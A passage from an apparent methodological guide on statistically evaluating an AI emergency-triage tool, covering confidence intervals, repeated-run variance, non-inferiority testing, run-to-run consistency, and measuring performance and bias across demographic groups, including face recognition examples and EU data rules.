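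- 94.4%, if the evaluator leaves out the refusals
- 85%, if refusals count as misses
- 95%, if refusals count as flags

How to count a refusal depends on what happens to the patient. If staff send every refused case straight to a doctor, a refusal counts as a flag. In the hospital group, patients without a flag wait, so a refusal counts as a miss. The refusal rate also belongs in the baseline, since a new model version could change it sharply.

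### Where the uncertainty comes from

A different sample of patients would have given a different score, and so might a second run on the same patients. Miller separates the two effects. If each of $n$ independent cases goes through the system $K$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a case's average score over infinitely many runs, so $\text{Var}(x)$ measures how much cases differ in difficulty. $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ is the average variance between runs on the same case. Extra runs reduce only this second term, while grading new patients reduces both. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two runs per case cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds.

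Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness setting instead, unless the deployed system uses the lower setting. Doing so changes the system under test and may not help. A case that the model got right 60% of the time may become always right, while one it got right 40% of the time becomes always wrong. This increases the differences between cases, which triple in one of Miller's examples.

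The formula also assumes independent cases, but visits from the same shift, or by the same patient, tend to resemble one another.

### Intervals for a proportion

The textbook 95% interval for a proportion, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. This approximation is poor when there are few errors. If a small site had 30 urgent patients and the tool caught all of them, the Wald interval would run from 100% to 100%, even though 30 patients are too few to show that the tool never misses an urgent case.

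The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that the data don't contradict, using the standard error that the rate itself would imply:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

This has roughly the same effect as adding two successes and two failures to the data, which pulls the interval's centre towards 50%. For the small site, the interval runs from 89% to 100%. An exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution directly and guarantees that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true value. It is usually a little wider.

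The choice between the Wald and Wilson intervals matters more when there are fewer positive cases. Anglin's example is a classifier with a recall of 88%. With 300 positive cases, the Wald interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%. With 30 positive cases, the Wald interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%. The lower ends of the intervals for 30 cases are more than four percentage points apart, and the hospital group's limit applies to the lower end.

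Researchers disagree about when the simpler formula is safe. Miller recommends it for evaluations with a large number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reply that specialised tests often have only tens or hundreds of questions. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the formula's nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data many times, also fell short of 95%, while Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones did well. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works with thousands of questions, but see no reason to guess how many are enough when the alternatives are just as easy to use.

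Later work mostly supports them. In Arawjo's simulations of tests with 15 to 100 items, the Wilson interval was the best choice for a single pass rate, and bootstrap intervals were overconfident in nearly every case. However, Arawjo found that one of Bowyer's Bayesian methods, for comparing two systems on the same questions, deteriorated above about 125 questions. For an ordinary proportion, there is now little reason to use anything but a Wilson or exact interval.

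### The range around 87.8%

The sensitivity estimate depends mostly on the ten missed patients among 1,500 unflagged visits. The exact 95% interval for ten in 1,500 is 0.32% to 1.22%, which corresponds to between 118 and 450 missed patients a month across all 36,800 unflagged visits. Treating the estimate of 1,760 detected patients as exact gives a sensitivity between 79.6% (1,760/(1,760 + 450)) and 93.7% (1,760/(1,760 + 118)).

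The 1,760 is itself an estimate, with a standard error of about 71. A second approximation includes it by working with the log-odds of sensitivity, which equal the logarithm of detected patients divided by missed ones:

$$\text{SE}(\text{log-odds}) \approx \sqrt{\left(\frac{71}{1{,}760}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{77}{245}\right)^2} \approx 0.32$$

Adding and subtracting 1.96 of these standard errors and converting back gives 79.4% to 93.0%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second fraction, the missed patients. Both methods treat the visits as independent and give a range of roughly 80% to 94% for the true figure. The Wald method would have given 81% to 94%, with a lower limit that is slightly too high.

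The plan requires the lower end of the range to be at least 85%, so the tool has not met its sensitivity limit. But most of the range lies above 85%, so the group has not shown that the true sensitivity is below it either. The sample is too small to show which side of the limit it falls on. If the true figure is 87.8%, the group would need about 640 urgent visits to show that it exceeds 85%, and a simple random sample would need nearly 13,000 visits to include that many. Checking more of the unflagged patients whom the hospital later admitted could reduce the total to about 6,000 visits, if misses are as concentrated among them as the group supposed.

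For planning, Anglin's sample-size table gives the number of positive cases needed to estimate a classifier's sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is 90%, an interval of ±5 percentage points takes about 145 positive cases, and one of ±2.5 points takes about 562. The total number of visits needed is higher if some visits are not positive cases.

### Allowing for related cases

When cases come in groups, the usual correction is the clustered standard error. For large samples, Miller's formula simplifies to

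$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c d_c^2}$$

The evaluator computes $d_c$ by subtracting the overall average from the score of each case in cluster $c$ and adding up the differences. If cases in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, the differences accumulate and the standard error grows. If they are no more alike than cases from different clusters, the differences partly cancel and the standard error is close to the ordinary one.

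The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it tripled Miller's standard error, but on RACE-H, another reading test, it added only 10%. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested models repeatedly in the same games, and intervals that allowed for the repetition were a median of 4.1 times wider than Wilson intervals.

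The design effect is the actual variance divided by the variance that independent cases would give. If it were 1.5 for the hospital's visits because the same nurses wrote many of the notes, the log-odds interval for sensitivity would widen to 77–94%. The group can estimate the design effect from its own data if it stores a nurse identifier with each grade.

With few clusters, the clustered standard error is unreliable. Bowyer and colleagues found that it gave poor coverage in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters did well. They knew of no ready-made frequentist method, but Anglin has since tested one. It puts the effective sample size into the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula (the latter is a simplified Wilson) and adds a correction for the number of clusters. In simulations with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, the Agresti–Coull version covered the true value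 94.7% of the time, compared with 93.0% without the correction. A hospital can calculate this in a spreadsheet, which probably makes it more practical than the Bayesian model.

### Fixed questions and the population behind them

The right interval also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a particular set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The hospital group needs benchmark accuracy for its fixed test set, where it wants to know whether the system has changed, and generalized accuracy for its live sample.

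Accuracy on a fixed test set and accuracy on all similar cases can have very different uncertainty. Suppose the test set has 500 cases and the group runs each five times. The tool always gets 400 right and 40 wrong, and it gets each of the other 60 right two-thirds of the time, so its accuracy is 88%. For these 500 cases, the only uncertainty is variation between runs, and the 95% interval is about ±0.6 points. For all similar cases, the interval is about ±2.5 points, because another 500 cases might be harder or easier. The narrower interval is the better one for detecting changes in the system, since the wider one could hide a real drop of one or two points. But it would greatly understate the uncertainty about the tool's accuracy for future patients.

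Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it assumes that

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \text{ability of the system} - \text{difficulty of the question}$$

and treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution whose spread the model estimates. Because all the systems answer the same questions, every system's results help to estimate each question's difficulty.

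The study applied these methods to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, which announced the study, describes the results on GPQA-Diamond, where the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy but different intervals. For generalized accuracy, the ordinary average had the widest intervals, averaging repeated runs narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. For benchmark accuracy, the ordinary average's intervals were much too wide. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not in generalized accuracy, so a buyer could not safely assume that the higher scorer would do better on new questions.

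The model can also reveal problems with the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that question writers assigned had little relation to how difficult the questions were for the language models. A hospital that asks doctors to pick "hard" cases for its fixed test set could find the same mismatch.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses similar models in Bayesian form. Before seeing the data, the evaluator states a prior, which is a range of plausible values. The method combines this with the results to give a posterior, an updated distribution of plausible values. The model is hierarchical, with runs grouped by question, questions by topic, and topics by domain. Estimates for small groups move towards the average of similar groups (partial pooling), which keeps them stable with fewer than 20 results per group.

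Partial pooling would appeal to the hospital group because of its smaller sites. If one site had 15 urgent patients in the sample and the tool missed four, the raw sensitivity of 73% would be very uncertain, and pooling would move the estimate towards the other sites' results. That is sensible if the misses were bad luck, but if the tool really does perform worse there, perhaps because the site's nurses write shorter notes, pooling makes the problem look smaller than it is. The group should publish the raw counts beside any pooled estimate.

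It should also check how a hierarchical model calculates overall accuracy. In one example from *HiBayES*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average is close to 78% because most questions tested reasoning, while the HiBayES estimate is about 65%, midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues prefer the midpoint, which makes sense if the number of questions per domain is arbitrary. But a hospital's patient numbers reflect actual use, so a site with 10,000 visits should count for more than one with 1,000.

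Mixed models, Bayesian or not, can also fit badly. On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, Luettgau and colleagues found that the AI models usually either passed a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt. A standard statistical model of success rates fitted the data worse than one that allowed for such extremes. I would not make either approach the hospital's main method.

The weighted estimate with an exact interval is easier for an outsider to check than a mixed model. The mixed model is more useful as a second analysis of the fixed test set, where the same cases recur.

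### Showing that the tool is no worse

The plan's 85% limit allows the tool to be five points worse than the nurses, but it ignores the uncertainty in the nurses' 90%. A full non-inferiority test includes the uncertainty in both figures. The evaluator starts by assuming that the tool is at least five points worse, and rejects that assumption only if the whole 95% interval for the difference (tool minus nurses) lies above −5 points.

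Suppose the nurses' 90% came from 400 urgent visits, which gives a standard error of 1.5 points. The tool's is about 3.4 points. The estimated difference is −2.2 points, and its interval is

$$-2.2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{3.4^2 + 1.5^2}$$

or about −9.5 to +5.1. The interval includes zero, so an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference (*p* is about 0.55). It also includes −9, which would mean 180 more missed patients a month. The tool has therefore failed to show non-inferiority, although a hospital that took "no significant difference" as a pass would have accepted it.

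Conversely, the tool could be significantly worse than the nurses and still pass. A much larger sample might give the same difference with an interval from −4.2 to −0.2, which excludes zero but stays within the five-point loss the hospital had decided in advance to accept.

Luettgau and colleagues make the same criticism of ordinary tests, but their own rule for equivalence has a similar weakness. They call two systems equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. The nurses' interval, about 87% to 93%, lies inside the tool's 80% to 94%, so a hospital that applied the rule would call the two equivalent, even though the tool could be ten points worse. It is safer to set the largest acceptable difference in advance.

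Testing both on the same patients can make the comparison much more precise. Suppose a silent trial included 400 urgent patients:

| | Tool flagged | Tool missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses caught | 340 | 20 | 360 |
| Nurses missed | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 352 | 48 | 400 |

The tool's sensitivity is 88% and the nurses' is 90%. If the group ignored the pairing, the interval for the difference would be −6.3 to +2.3 points, and the tool would fail. A paired analysis uses only the 32 patients on whom they disagreed, plus the total:

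$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{400}\sqrt{(20+12) - \frac{(20-12)^2}{400}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

The interval is now −4.8 to +0.8, and the tool passes. For smaller paired samples, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one patient to each of the two disagreement cells. Here it gives the same result to one decimal place. Pairing helps only if both sides tend to be right on the same patients and the group keeps each patient's two results together.

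### Repeated runs

Average accuracy also doesn't show how often a system changes its answer to the same question. NIST's announcement describes two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. In one, the models read small tables. They were fairly consistent on each question, and some questions were much harder than others. In the other, the models judged whether arguments were valid, and their answers to the same question varied more.

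Consistent and intermittent misses are different problems for patients. If the tool always misses strokes that nurses describe in an unusual way, the hospital can write a rule for such notes. If it flags a patient on three runs out of five, that patient's place in the queue depends on chance. Running the tool three times and flagging anyone it flagged at least once would catch about 94% of such patients. However, this would also produce more false flags, and it would not help patients whom the tool always misses.

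Rabanser and colleagues measure this with outcome consistency. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs on which the system succeeds at task $t$, the score over $T$ tasks works out as

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_t \hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t)$$

A task scores 1 if the system succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five, and 0.04 if it succeeds on three. A system that always fails therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. The score is also inflated when there are few runs. With five runs, a system that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of zero.

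A study of 15 models on two benchmarks found that reliability, a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability, had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases while accuracy rose. The study covers AI agents on general tasks, so it is weak evidence of how consistent a particular triage tool will be.

*ALLMTS* (2026) ran four medical triage methods ten times on each of 50 scenarios. The best method, which applied clinical guidelines step by step, gave the correct urgency band on all ten runs for 47 scenarios. A model that searched the web changed its answer between runs on 13 scenarios. A third method, which read the guideline as a whole, was almost as consistent as the best but got one scenario wrong on all ten runs. Repeating the runs would not have exposed this error without a reference answer.

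Whole-test scores can also vary between identical runs. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) ran the same models three times on the same clinical questions, with identical settings. On one measure of how well the models backed their claims with quotations, GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7. A hospital that ran the test once before an update and once after could easily mistake a difference like the 8.5 points between the first two runs for an improvement.

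Systems that take actions need a stricter comparison, because two runs could both count as successes while ordering different doses. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) points out that earlier medical studies of repeatability compared answers, such as a triage level, rather than the orders an AI agent places. The hospital's tool only flags and summarises, so the group can compare its flags and the critical facts in its summaries across the five runs, and record how many runs agreed for each test case. The baseline must include these counts as well as the average so that next year's team can tell a case that has started to fail from one that always failed occasionally.

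## Choosing demographic groups and measuring performance in each

The hospital group's sensitivity of 87.8% is an average over all urgent patients. Suppose the tool found 88% of urgent patients in general but only 60% of those who need an interpreter, who make up 6% of visits. Their results would lower the overall figure by less than two points, too little to notice in an estimate that could be off by seven points.

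*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known demonstration of this problem. Buolamwini and Gebru ran 1,270 photographs of African and European members of parliament through three commercial products that guess a person's gender. IBM's product was wrong about 12% of the time overall, but 0.3% of the time for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women.

Face recognition, which identifies a person instead of guessing their gender, has improved a great deal since then, but large differences remain. In 2019 NIST found that most algorithms' ability to match two photographs of the same person varied between demographic groups. Its current tests search for people in a database of about 350,000. A false alarm occurs when the software returns a match for someone who isn't in the database. In one example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics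 Leaderboard* (2025), the false alarm rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. The database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gave the software more chances to find a lookalike, but this probably explains only a small part of the difference. In an example from *Face Recognition* (2026), Grother's talk about NIST's tests, about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women produced a false alarm, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for East European men.

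False alarms like these can lead to an arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026.

### Which groups to measure

Anti-discrimination law provides a first list of groups to measure, typically including those defined by sex, age, disability, religion, race and ethnic origin. The list usually leaves out other groups that a system may serve badly, such as homeless people, and it doesn't show where a particular system is likely to fail.

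Knowing what causes errors helps evaluators choose which groups to compare. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes many missed matches to poor photographs, for instance when the lighting is too dim for dark skin or nobody adjusts the camera for a very tall or short person. False alarms occur even with good photographs, possibly because the training data contained too few faces from a group. An airport with poor lighting should therefore compare missed matches by skin tone, even if its supplier has balanced the training data.

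In triage, nurses may write shorter notes when they speak to a patient through an interpreter, which would give the tool less information. Women with heart problems are another concern. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a study of gender bias in AI triage, cites evidence that women with a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart wait longer for evaluation than men with equivalent symptoms. A tool trained on past triage decisions could learn the same pattern.

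The make-up of the local population determines which groups the hospitals can measure. A group that accounts for one visit in a thousand includes about two urgent patients a month, so a percentage would be meaningless, but a doctor could still read both patients' notes. Consultation can identify groups that the hospitals' records don't code. An interpreter or a patients' association might point out that carers often speak for people with learning disabilities, so the triage note describes the carer's worries instead of the patient's symptoms. The hospitals should consult people before they draw the sample, while they can still record who these patients are.

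Software can also search for poorly served groups that nobody thought of. One simple method is a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the patients by whichever characteristic (age, site, language, hour of arrival) best separates the tool's errors from its successes. With enough characteristics, it will nearly always find some group with a high error rate, which may be due to chance. The evaluator should therefore search half the data and check the result on the other half. The hospitals' sample contains only ten missed patients, far too few for such a search, but its 225 false flags might be enough.

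Published studies rarely give buyers performance results for each demographic group. Lunde reviewed studies of cleared AI devices and found that most were observational, with small, homogeneous samples and few subgroup analyses. The studies also often excluded vulnerable patients.

### Combinations and category boundaries

Some failures affect only a combination of groups. In Grother's results for a Clearview AI algorithm, men were generally easier to recognise than women, but among teenagers the reverse was true, which an average over all ages would hide. When the software searched for people whose stored photograph was taken ten years earlier, in early adolescence, it missed 22.3% of the males and 15.5% of the females.

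Combining two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and two language categories gives 80 groups, with an average of 25 urgent patients a month in each. The hospitals should choose a handful for which there is a plausible reason to expect worse performance, such as women under 50 with chest pain. In a study that Young and Matthews cite, women under 50 in hospital with a heart attack were more than twice as likely to die there as men of the same age, but there was no significant difference after age 74.

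Category boundaries matter as much as the choice of groups. Suppose the tool flags 94 of 100 urgent East Asian patients and 38 of 50 urgent South Asian patients. If both groups are labelled "Asian", its sensitivity is 88%, about the same as for everyone else, but for South Asian patients alone it is 76%. NIST separates East Asia from South Asia for a similar reason, although it combines several countries within each region to get enough photographs.

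The plan should also fix the group boundaries, since moving an age limit from 75 to 80 could create or remove a gap in performance. If the law allows, the hospitals should store exact ages and the most detailed ethnic categories available so that a later team can regroup the data.

### Obtaining group data

Self-report is usually the best source for ethnicity, language and disability. But unconscious patients can't answer, and nearly all of them are urgent, so data would be missing most often for the patients who matter most for sensitivity. The hospitals should fill in what they can from earlier visits and report the remaining patients as a separate "unknown" group.

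Linked records, such as a family doctor's file, can supply more of the missing data, but they may be out of date or contain a clerk's guess at the patient's ethnicity. Records can conflict even on sex. About 0.2% of the people in NIST's database had photographs recorded under different sexes, perhaps because of typing errors or because they had changed the sex they reported. NIST had no detailed data on ethnicity, so it used country of birth instead. It left out countries such as France and the United States, where recent migration between continents makes birthplace a poor guide to ethnicity.

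When there are no such records, evaluators sometimes infer ethnicity from names and addresses. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the ethnic make-up of everyone who has a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives:

$$P(g \mid s, a) = \frac{P(g \mid s)\,P(a \mid g)}{\sum_h P(h \mid s)\,P(a \mid h)}$$

Here $g$ is an ethnic group, $s$ is the surname and $a$ is the area, so $P(a \mid g)$ is the share of the group's members who live in that area. The sum runs over all ethnic groups $h$. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each ethnic group.

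Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the tool's sensitivity is 80% for a minority and 90% for everyone else. Of the urgent patients whom the method labels as minority, 70% really belong to it, and so do 4% of those it labels as majority. The measured sensitivities are then

$$0.70 \times 80\% + 0.30 \times 90\% = 83\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.04 \times 80\% + 0.96 \times 90\% = 89.6\%$$

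and a gap of 10 points has shrunk to 6.6.

The bias can also make the measured gap too large. The method works best for people with distinctive surnames who live in segregated areas. If these people are also more likely to need an interpreter, the tool may serve them worse than other members of the same minority. Asking a few hundred randomly chosen patients for their ethnicity would show how often the labels are wrong and for whom.

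Evaluators can compare a system's performance between places instead of labelling individuals by demographic group. When US regulators imposed a five-year ban on face recognition in the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's stores, they noted higher false alarm rates in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This kind of comparison takes little effort, but it can't show which customers in a mixed neighbourhood the software misidentified.

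### Sensitive data under EU law

European Union data protection law treats age and sex as ordinary personal data, but it restricts "special categories" such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation much more tightly. An ethnicity inferred from a surname is probably restricted too.

The 2026 amendments put the rule on using such data to detect bias in the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*. The provider of a high-risk system may use special-category data in exceptional cases, as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Data protection law still applies, and the provider must also meet six conditions:

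- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or can access it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
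- The provider's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The article extends this permission to deployers, such as the hospitals, and to systems that are not high-risk. The same conditions apply, and the suspected bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union law that made this change, explains that deployers' actions can also cause bias. The National Law Review reports that, before the law passed, the EU's data protection bodies asked for such use to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" test, but deployers have to judge for themselves what meets it.

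Two of the conditions complicate a baseline. The ban on sharing appears to prevent the hospitals from sending patients' ethnicity to the vendor, so they would have to calculate the results themselves. Under the deletion rule, next year's team may not have this year's labels. The hospitals can keep each group's totals and sampling weights instead, but they may have to merge totals so small that they could identify someone.

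### Gaps, ratios and the worst group

Suppose the hospitals have graded these urgent patients:

| | No interpreter | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 600 | 120 |
| Flagged by the tool | 530 | 96 |
| Sensitivity | 88.3% | 80.0% |
| Share missed | 11.7% | 20.0% |

The simplest measure is the gap between the two groups, which is 8.3 percentage points here (95% interval 1.5 to 16.7, combining the groups' Wilson intervals). The tool would miss about ten fewer patients with an interpreter each month if it did as well for them as for the others.

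A ratio depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. The ratio of the two sensitivities is 0.91, but the tool misses patients with an interpreter 1.7 times as often as those without one. The hospitals' ratio of 0.91 would pass the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact. Researchers now apply the same cut-off in many other fields (Narla, 2026, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*).

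A ratio can also improve without any benefit to the disadvantaged group. One of Narla's loan models predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. An adjustment meant to make the model fairer brought the ratio to 0.97, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from less than 4%. The true default rate was 20%. Evaluators should always report the rates behind a ratio.

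Reporting the worst group's result avoids having to choose a reference group, but that result is very sensitive to chance. If ten groups each had 50 urgent patients and a true sensitivity of 88%, the worst group's measured sensitivity would average about 81%, and the gap between best and worst would average about 14 points. In Narla's analysis of criminal risk scores, the test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Excluding them reduced the largest gap in error rates for one model from 1.000, the highest possible value, to 0.296. But if evaluators drop small groups from a report, nobody will look for problems there, so it is better to list them with their counts and leave them out of the summary measure.

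NIST reports two summaries of how error rates differ between groups, both required by an international standard for face recognition. One divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The first can't be calculated if any group has zero errors, as is common in small samples.

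The gap in sensitivity, published with the counts for every group, is probably the best main measure for the hospitals. No measure can reveal a bias that the reference answers share, such as when the doctors who grade the cases also underrate women's chest pain.

### Why error rates and predictive values conflict

The hospitals might also want a flag to be equally reliable for everyone, but they generally can't have both this and equal error rates. Suppose 5% of younger patients and 10% of patients over 75 are urgent, and the tool has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 96.2% for both groups. A flag is then correct 55% of the time for younger patients and 72% of the time for older ones, because more of the older patients are urgent.

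The reason is an identity that links the false positive rate (the share of non-urgent patients whom the tool flags) to the positive predictive value (PPV):

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

Here $p$ is the share of patients who are urgent. Correct flags make up $p \times \text{sensitivity}$ of all visits. Multiplying this by $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ gives the false flags, and dividing by $1-p$ expresses them as a share of the non-urgent patients. If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same PPV but a different $p$, their false positive rates must differ, unless every flag is correct. Chouldechova published this result in 2017. To have a PPV of 55% and a sensitivity of 88% in both age groups, the tool would have to wrongly flag 8.0% of non-urgent older patients and 3.8% of non-urgent younger ones.

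American courts use a tool called COMPAS to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both sets of figures were correct, which was possible because the recorded rate of reoffending differed between the two groups.

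People who favour equal error rates argue from the interests of the person being judged. A defendant who will not reoffend has an interest in not being labelled dangerous, and it seems unfair for the risk of that label to depend on what other members of the same group do. The argument is stronger if the underlying reoffending rates are suspect, for instance because police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods.

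The argument for equal predictive values is that a judge or doctor who sees a score needs it to mean the same for everyone. Equalising error rates also tends to require a different threshold for each group, so two people with the same risk would be treated differently because of their race or age, which may be illegal. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, so they can differ between groups even if the risk estimates are accurate and the same threshold applies to everyone.

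For the hospitals, equal sensitivity seems more important, because a miss can do far more harm than a false flag. The plan should state this choice before the results come in, and the report should still include each group's predictive values. There would be a stronger case for equal false positive rates where a false positive can put somebody in jail.

### Paired prompts

For systems that read or write text, evaluators can use paired prompts, which are two versions of the same input that differ only in the person described. Comparing the two outputs separates the effect of how a note describes the patient from real differences in symptoms, which live comparisons can't do.

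Young and Matthews made 9,346 such pairs from the records of a Boston emergency department. They swapped the patient's gender and first name, choosing names typical of the patient's race so that the swap didn't also suggest a different race. Five AI models rated each version's urgency on a five-level scale. The share of pairs with different ratings ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super.

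These shares don't show whether either gender is worse off. When DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the two versions differently, it gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man. The ratio was 1.34 for Gemini-3-Flash. Nemotron changed its ratings most often, but it gave the man the less urgent rating slightly more often than the woman. An ordinary comparison between groups could have missed DeepSeek's bias, because the model's ratings corresponded to later hospital admissions about equally well for men and women.

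A model may also change its answer because the wording changed, regardless of what the new words mean. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had found AI models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. With paraphrases as the control, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method still detected a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

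Young and Matthews compared their results with a rerun of the same text, which changed 0.4% of Gemini's ratings. That controls for random variation but not for sensitivity to wording, so some of the 9.9% to 43.8% may have little to do with gender. The lopsided ratios are harder to explain by wording, since a model that reacted only to wording should favour men about as often as women.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) has a similar weakness. It added one phrase about the patient's background to each case, told the models to ignore anything non-clinical, and turned off random variation in the output. But the comparison case had no added phrase, so a change in the rating might have come from the extra text rather than the background it described. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the comparison case, one of the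 controls that Yang and colleagues propose, would help to separate the two effects.

The hospitals could take 500 notes from the fixed test set and run three versions of each: the original, one with the gender swapped, and a paraphrase that changes about as many words. Suppose the paraphrase changes the flag in 38 cases and the gender swap in 42, a negligible difference. If the tool flags only the man in 30 of those 42 pairs and only the woman in 12, however, chance would produce such an imbalance only about 1% of the time. The hospitals should also compare the probabilities the tool states, because a fall from 95% to 85% may not change the flag.

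Doctors then have to judge whether each change is wrong, since sex is sometimes medically relevant. Young and Matthews left out pregnancy-related cases for this reason. Another option is to remove demographic information. When they removed name, age and gender, the share of pairs that Gemini rated differently fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, and agreement with human triage fell only slightly. But removing age could be risky for some patients, because the same symptoms can be more dangerous at 80 than at 20. When Young and Matthews put age back for DeepSeek, some of the bias against women returned.

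Paired prompts also can't replace the live comparison. If the tool misses patients who use an interpreter because their notes are short, changing the patient's language in a long, complete note will not reveal the problem.

### How many patients each group needs

The number of urgent patients needed in each of two equal-sized groups is roughly

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

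where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two sensitivities and $\bar p$ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Telling 90% from 80% takes about 199 urgent patients per group. Telling 90% from 85% takes about 686.

Patients with an interpreter account for 6% of visits, so about 120 of the 2,000 urgent patients each month have one. Reaching 199 would take about seven weeks, even if doctors graded every visit with an interpreter. Those who are also over 75 account for 1% of visits, or 20 urgent patients a month, so reaching 199 would take ten months. Both time estimates assume that 5% of visits in each group are urgent.

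The hospitals can manage with fewer patients from a small group if they have many from the comparison group. If the comparison group is five times as large, about 110 patients from the small group and 550 from the comparison group are enough to tell 80% from 90%. The sample of about 640 urgent visits needed to check the overall sensitivity limit would already include about 600 patients without an interpreter, but only about 38 with one. Grading all 2,400 of the month's visits with an interpreter would raise the number of urgent ones from 38 to about 120. This would take about 240 hours, with two doctors each spending three minutes per visit.

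The smallest groups can't meet the plan's 85% minimum for the lower end of the interval. Even if the tool flagged all 20 urgent patients in a group, the lower end of the Wilson interval would be 84%.

### Pooling small groups

The partial pooling that hierarchical models apply to small sites also works for small demographic groups. In its simplest form,

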